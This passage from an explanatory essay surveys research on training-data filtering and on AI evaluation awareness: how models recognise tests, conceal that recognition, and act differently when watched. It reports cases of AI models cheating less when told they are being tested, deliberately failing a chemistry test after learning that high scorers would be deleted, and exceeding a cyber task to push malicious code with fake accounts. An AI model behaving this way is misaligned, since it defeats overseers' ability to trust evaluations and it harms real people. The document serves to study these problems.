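Later work has found more examples of this ability. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) cites an experiment in which models trained to pick risky options could describe themselves as risky, although nobody had told them they were. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts from earlier training to interpret examples they see later.

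Inferring one harmless fact is far from rebuilding a technical field. The model in the Paris experiment had to choose from cities it already knew, and its new training data consisted of clues to the five answers. A field contains thousands of facts that the model has never seen, and the clues to them lie among billions of irrelevant sentences. *Connecting the Dots* describes the models of 2024 as unlikely to make this kind of inference where it would be dangerous.

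Models have become much more capable since then, and how much missing knowledge they could now recover depends on the subject. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) uses an earlier distinction between systematic facts, which follow from rules, and arbitrary facts, which someone has to observe. A model can work out which of two numbers is larger without having seen the pair, but it can't deduce the year a novel came out. Mathematics is largely systematic, and AI has recently helped produce a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution of the Navier–Stokes equations that blows up. A strong model might therefore recover a good deal of deleted mathematics, but it could not work out the result of a laboratory measurement in the same way.

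Much of science lies in between, because existing knowledge makes some guesses more plausible than others. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models on materials science and genomics, and the models correctly proposed some results from after their training data ended. But they prove that the less plausible the guesses are, the more errors come with such discoveries. If each guess has a one-in-ten chance of being true, a model will produce on average nine false statements for every true one, and someone would have to test them all to find out which to believe.

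A cleaner experiment would be to train a model only on old text and see whether it can work out later science. *Introducing talkie*, from April 2026, presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained on nothing written after 1930. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis suggested testing whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could derive general relativity. The article treats this as an open question.

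### Supplying what is missing

A user can also give the model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and their filtered models answered them well when the relevant summary was in the prompt. A model with a search tool could find such text itself. A few examples can help too. Talkie was trained on text from before programming languages existed, but after seeing some Python functions, it solved a few programming problems when given 100 attempts at each. One problem was to decode a simple cipher, which it did by copying the encoding function and changing a plus sign to a minus.

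This weakness is less serious if the user must already have the dangerous document, since they could read it themselves, but the model may still explain it or help them apply it. The weakness can even be useful to a company that runs its model on its own servers. The company could connect a filtered model to a specialist database only for trusted researchers.

Once a model has been retrained on the removed material, that material no longer has to be in the prompt. Maiwald and colleagues found that modest further training on the removed data restored almost all the performance that filtering had taken from protein models, which learn from protein sequences instead of words. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found in *DETER* that filtering a subject and also actively suppressing it during pretraining made it considerably harder to relearn than filtering alone did.

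### Why this can work when deleting race does not

A lender that deletes race from its data usually leaves many proxies for it, and in the earlier hiring example such proxies restored most of the bias. The hiring model only had to infer which of two groups an applicant belonged to, and a rough estimate was enough to change the scores. Detailed technical knowledge is harder to recover because a small share of documents contains most of it, and a rough guess at a procedure usually doesn't work.

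The city in the Paris experiment is more like race than like a technical field, because thousands of clues pointed to it. The same is true of rudeness. When other researchers filtered toxic text out of training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from few documents, but fails for general tendencies such as rudeness, which don't require precise knowledge.

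Even within one subject, some knowledge is easier to recover than the rest. Maiwald and colleagues removed all viral proteins from their training data and compared models of different sizes. As the filtered models grew, their predictions of the effects of mutations in viral proteins improved about a third as much as the unfiltered models' did. The filtered models must have learned this from other proteins. Filtering harmed predictions of whether a viral protein stays stable less than predictions of how well the virus thrives, perhaps because stability depends on chemistry that all proteins share.

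A developer can remove more of this overlapping evidence by filtering out more text on neighbouring subjects, but the model then loses some knowledge of those subjects too. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the strictest filters kept out the most medical knowledge but also made the models worse at everything else.

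## Do AI models work out that they are being tested?

Leading language models can usually recognise a test when someone asks them whether they are in one, and some newer models raise the possibility without being asked. Some models act much the same whether or not they think they are being tested, but in one small experiment a recent model cheated far less after a researcher told it that it was in a test.

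Hiding a test from a model is more like hiding an applicant's sex than like filtering a technical subject out of training data, because whether the model is being tested is a single yes-or-no fact that many clues point to. The model may also use what it learned in training about how researchers test models, which is called out-of-context reasoning.

### Why testers hide the test

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's ability to tell that it is being tested rather than used for real. O'Brien describes two kinds of test that it can spoil in *Evaluation Awareness*. Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as finding weaknesses in software, and a model could fail one on purpose to seem harmless. Propensity tests measure what a model tends to do, such as whether it deceives users or resists being shut down, and a model could pass one by behaving well only when it thinks it is being checked.

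A model that believes it is in a simulation may also behave worse than usual, doing things it would not do to real people. So a tester who learns that a model suspected a test may still not know whether the result makes the model look too safe or too dangerous.

### What gives a test away

In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six small open models whether a prompt came from a test or real use, and had them explain their answers. Another AI model then sorted the explanations. In some, the models cited format, such as multiple-choice answers, or made-up details, such as invented websites. In others, they recalled a known benchmark or considered why anyone would ask such a question.

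In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, format and made-up details accounted for over 90 percent of the reasons. In models with around 12 billion, they accounted for about 60 percent, and recall and reasoning about purpose for about 35 percent, a larger share than in the smaller models. Singh and Chaudhary then rewrote prompts that the models had confidently called tests, to remove the telltale wording. The smaller version of Microsoft's Phi-3 model changed its verdict on 60 percent of these prompts, but the larger version did so on only 48 percent.

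All these models are much smaller than the leading ones, and the reasons a model writes down may not be the ones that produced its answer. But if the trend continues, better wording will help less and less, because the situation itself suggests a test. However naturally the emails are written, it is suspicious when an AI assistant starts work at a company and within an hour finds proof of fraud, a plan to replace the assistant, and the password it would need to stop the plan.

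The computing environment can also reveal to a model that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, describes an exercise in *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* Its researchers put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated environment for safe testing, and asked it to find out how and why it was there. From traces left in the environment, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred an employee's full name and pieced together a timeline of the institute's research. It also concluded that it was in a test. The researchers tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information.

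The agent was told to investigate, so the exercise doesn't show that an agent busy with another task would do the same. It does show how hard it is to remove every clue. Deleting more doesn't solve the problem, because an unusually empty environment can itself suggest a test.

### How well models recognise tests

Joe Needham and colleagues made the first large measurement of this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models whether each came from a test or from real use. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of a model working as an agent, on the AUC scale, where random guessing scores 0.5.

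Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues updated the method in *EvalDetectBench* (September 2026). They used 413 transcripts from tests, including ones that developers rely on in their own safety reports, and 333 from real use. They wrote or adapted 20 questions, some direct and some indirect, such as whether a slightly wrong answer would hurt anyone. A question that works well on one model can be almost useless on another, so they chose up to five for each model. A transcript's score is the share of those questions to which the model answers "test".

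| Model | Released | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, Qwen 3.5 | December 2025 to March 2026 | 0.78–0.81 |

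Each company's newest model in the table did best. These scores can't be compared directly with those from 2025, because the transcripts and questions differ.

Models can interpret the same clue differently. In one transcript, a model was asked for a spreadsheet of profits and losses and told that someone would grade the final message. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the mention of grading as decisive evidence of a test. GPT-5.4 judged the task to be practical because real workplaces also review people's work.

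Writing style can mislead models about whether a session is a test. When Li and colleagues showed models transcripts of real coding sessions, every model judged those written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most like real use, because of Claude's writing style. When the researchers kept only the users' first requests, the requests made to Claude looked the most like tests. The models also called real sessions tests about half the time, so they can suspect a test very often without being good at recognising one.

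### Recognising a test without saying so

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

How worrying this is depends on how often the model also suspects a test during ordinary work. If it did so in 90 percent of real tasks, its suspicion would hardly help it tell tests from real tasks. If it did so in only 5 percent, it would distinguish them very well, but its suspicions would still often be wrong because tests are rare. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 tasks are tests. The model would then suspect 96 of the tests and 495 of the real tasks, so about five in six of its suspicions would be wrong. If it took less care whenever it suspected a test, real people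 would bear most of the risk.

O'Brien reports that when UK AISI tested Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Claude model, the model correctly identified tests 80 percent of the time but said so in only 2.3 percent of interactions. Its predecessor identified tests 72 percent of the time and said so in 11 percent of interactions. A tester who relied on what Opus 4.6 disclosed would have missed nearly all the cases where it recognized a test.

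The 2.3 and 96 percent figures come from different tests and may count different things, so they should not be read as a rise. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that in about 29 percent of transcripts from another set of tests, Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the same line, privately considered that it was being tested.

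Researchers with access to a model's internal numbers can look for awareness that it doesn't express. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, did this with six open models of 7 to 49 billion parameters. They compared the models' internal numbers on prompts that mentioned a real user with those on prompts that mentioned an AI evaluator. They then used the average difference to separate real conversations from benchmark questions. In every model, this method reached an AUC above 0.7 in at least one layer.

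At least 94 percent of each model's answers to an honesty test contained no sign that it suspected a test. The internal measure also poorly predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test, with a correlation that never exceeded 0.19. One reason may be that the measure partly picks up how benchmark questions are written rather than anything like a belief about being in a test. But when the researchers pushed a model's internal numbers towards the test side, it mentioned tests more often, so the measure doesn't only pick up writing style.

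### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

The clearest recent example is a small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the LessWrong user peralice (2026). The task was designed to tempt a model into taking a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the instructions began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent.

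The work took a couple of days and the result comes from a single task, so the author calls it tentative. The added line might also have reminded the model that its conduct mattered, whether or not it had already suspected a test. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task that had exploitable flaws but was not designed as a trap. This fits the idea that it behaves better when it recognises a trap.

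According to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *ШІ поводиться інакше, коли знає, що за ним спостерігають* (2026), researchers in India gave ten mostly older models everyday dilemmas in which following a rule meant going against a quality such as compassion. They found that rule-following differed by 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model, between prompts that mentioned a possible check and prompts that ruled out oversight.

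Anthropic's own audits also suggest that models' choices are affected when they think they are being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, the company's reviewing system judged that the model had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a choice. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether this made the model's behavior better or worse, or by how much.

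*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

These findings may conflict less than they seem to. Fable 5.1 and 5.2 reacted very differently to the same sentence, so a result for one model may not hold for the next. Studies that compare runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't may also be comparing different scenarios. Mythos Preview's suspicions rose sharply in scenarios about resisting shutdown, which may also have made misbehaviour more likely. Suspicion could then improve its behaviour without the comparison showing it. Adding one sentence to an otherwise identical task avoids this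 problem, so I would give the Fable result more weight than its size suggests.

 

### Telling a model that its target is real

In July 2026 UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the task in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI says no harm resulted.

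The model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes a simulated replay in which UK AISI told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. This did not lower the rate of attacks, which suggests that the model's mistake did not cause the original attack.

The model may not have believed the statement, which was false in the replay. But *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people, and that its arguments for thinking the targets were simulated were invalid. The claim to be in a simulation may therefore have been more of an excuse than a reason, in which case better information would not have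 stopped the attacks.

Newer Claude models attacked less in the replay and said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the drop in attacks.

### What testers can do

Testers can make their tests more realistic, tell the model openly that it is in a test, or try to measure what it believes.

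Making tests realistic takes work, and the tests have to improve as the models do. Claude Opus 4.6 identified even the least recognisable tests in EvalDetectBench, conversations produced by an automated auditing tool called Petri, 78 to 96 percent of the time, depending on the question. OpenAI researchers have proposed starting from a real conversation and having the model under test rewrite the last reply. This requires access to users' conversations, and Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model's style remained even after they replaced the last nine messages. Realism can also be dangerous. Internet access makes a test more like real work, but it also let Mythos 5 reach a real software project.

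Telling the model that it is being tested is easy and removes the need to hide anything. But testers then learn only how it behaves when it knows about the test, and a model like Fable 5.2 may behave much better then than it usually does. Information about the stakes can also distort a capability test. O'Brien describes a chemistry test in which OpenAI's o3 found a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out the right answers and then failed on purpose.

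Disclosure is also risky if it is wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a configuration error, the models were connected to the open internet, and they broke into other organisations' real systems.

In its written principles for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. A developer who achieved this would have little reason to hide tests. But to check for this consistency, testers need at least some situations that the model believes are real.

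Measuring whether a model believes it is being tested lets testers judge how far to trust a result. Asking the model is affordable, since repeating all of Li and colleagues' main experiments would cost about $2,600. But the question may make the model suspect a test, and the model may lie. Testers could instead read the model's internal numbers, but outside testers seldom have that access to commercial models. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, expects more capable models to be better at concealing their awareness of being tested.

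Researchers with access to a model's internals can also try to change its belief about whether it is being tested. Kaplan describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting its internal numbers, they made it act during a test as it did with real users. But strong adjustments can damage a model. In Heidari and colleagues' experiments, some caused a model to return empty answers.

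Even with an accurate measurement, testers may be unable to reach a verdict. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought it was in a simulation. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because a model that recognised the test might have behaved well only for that reason.
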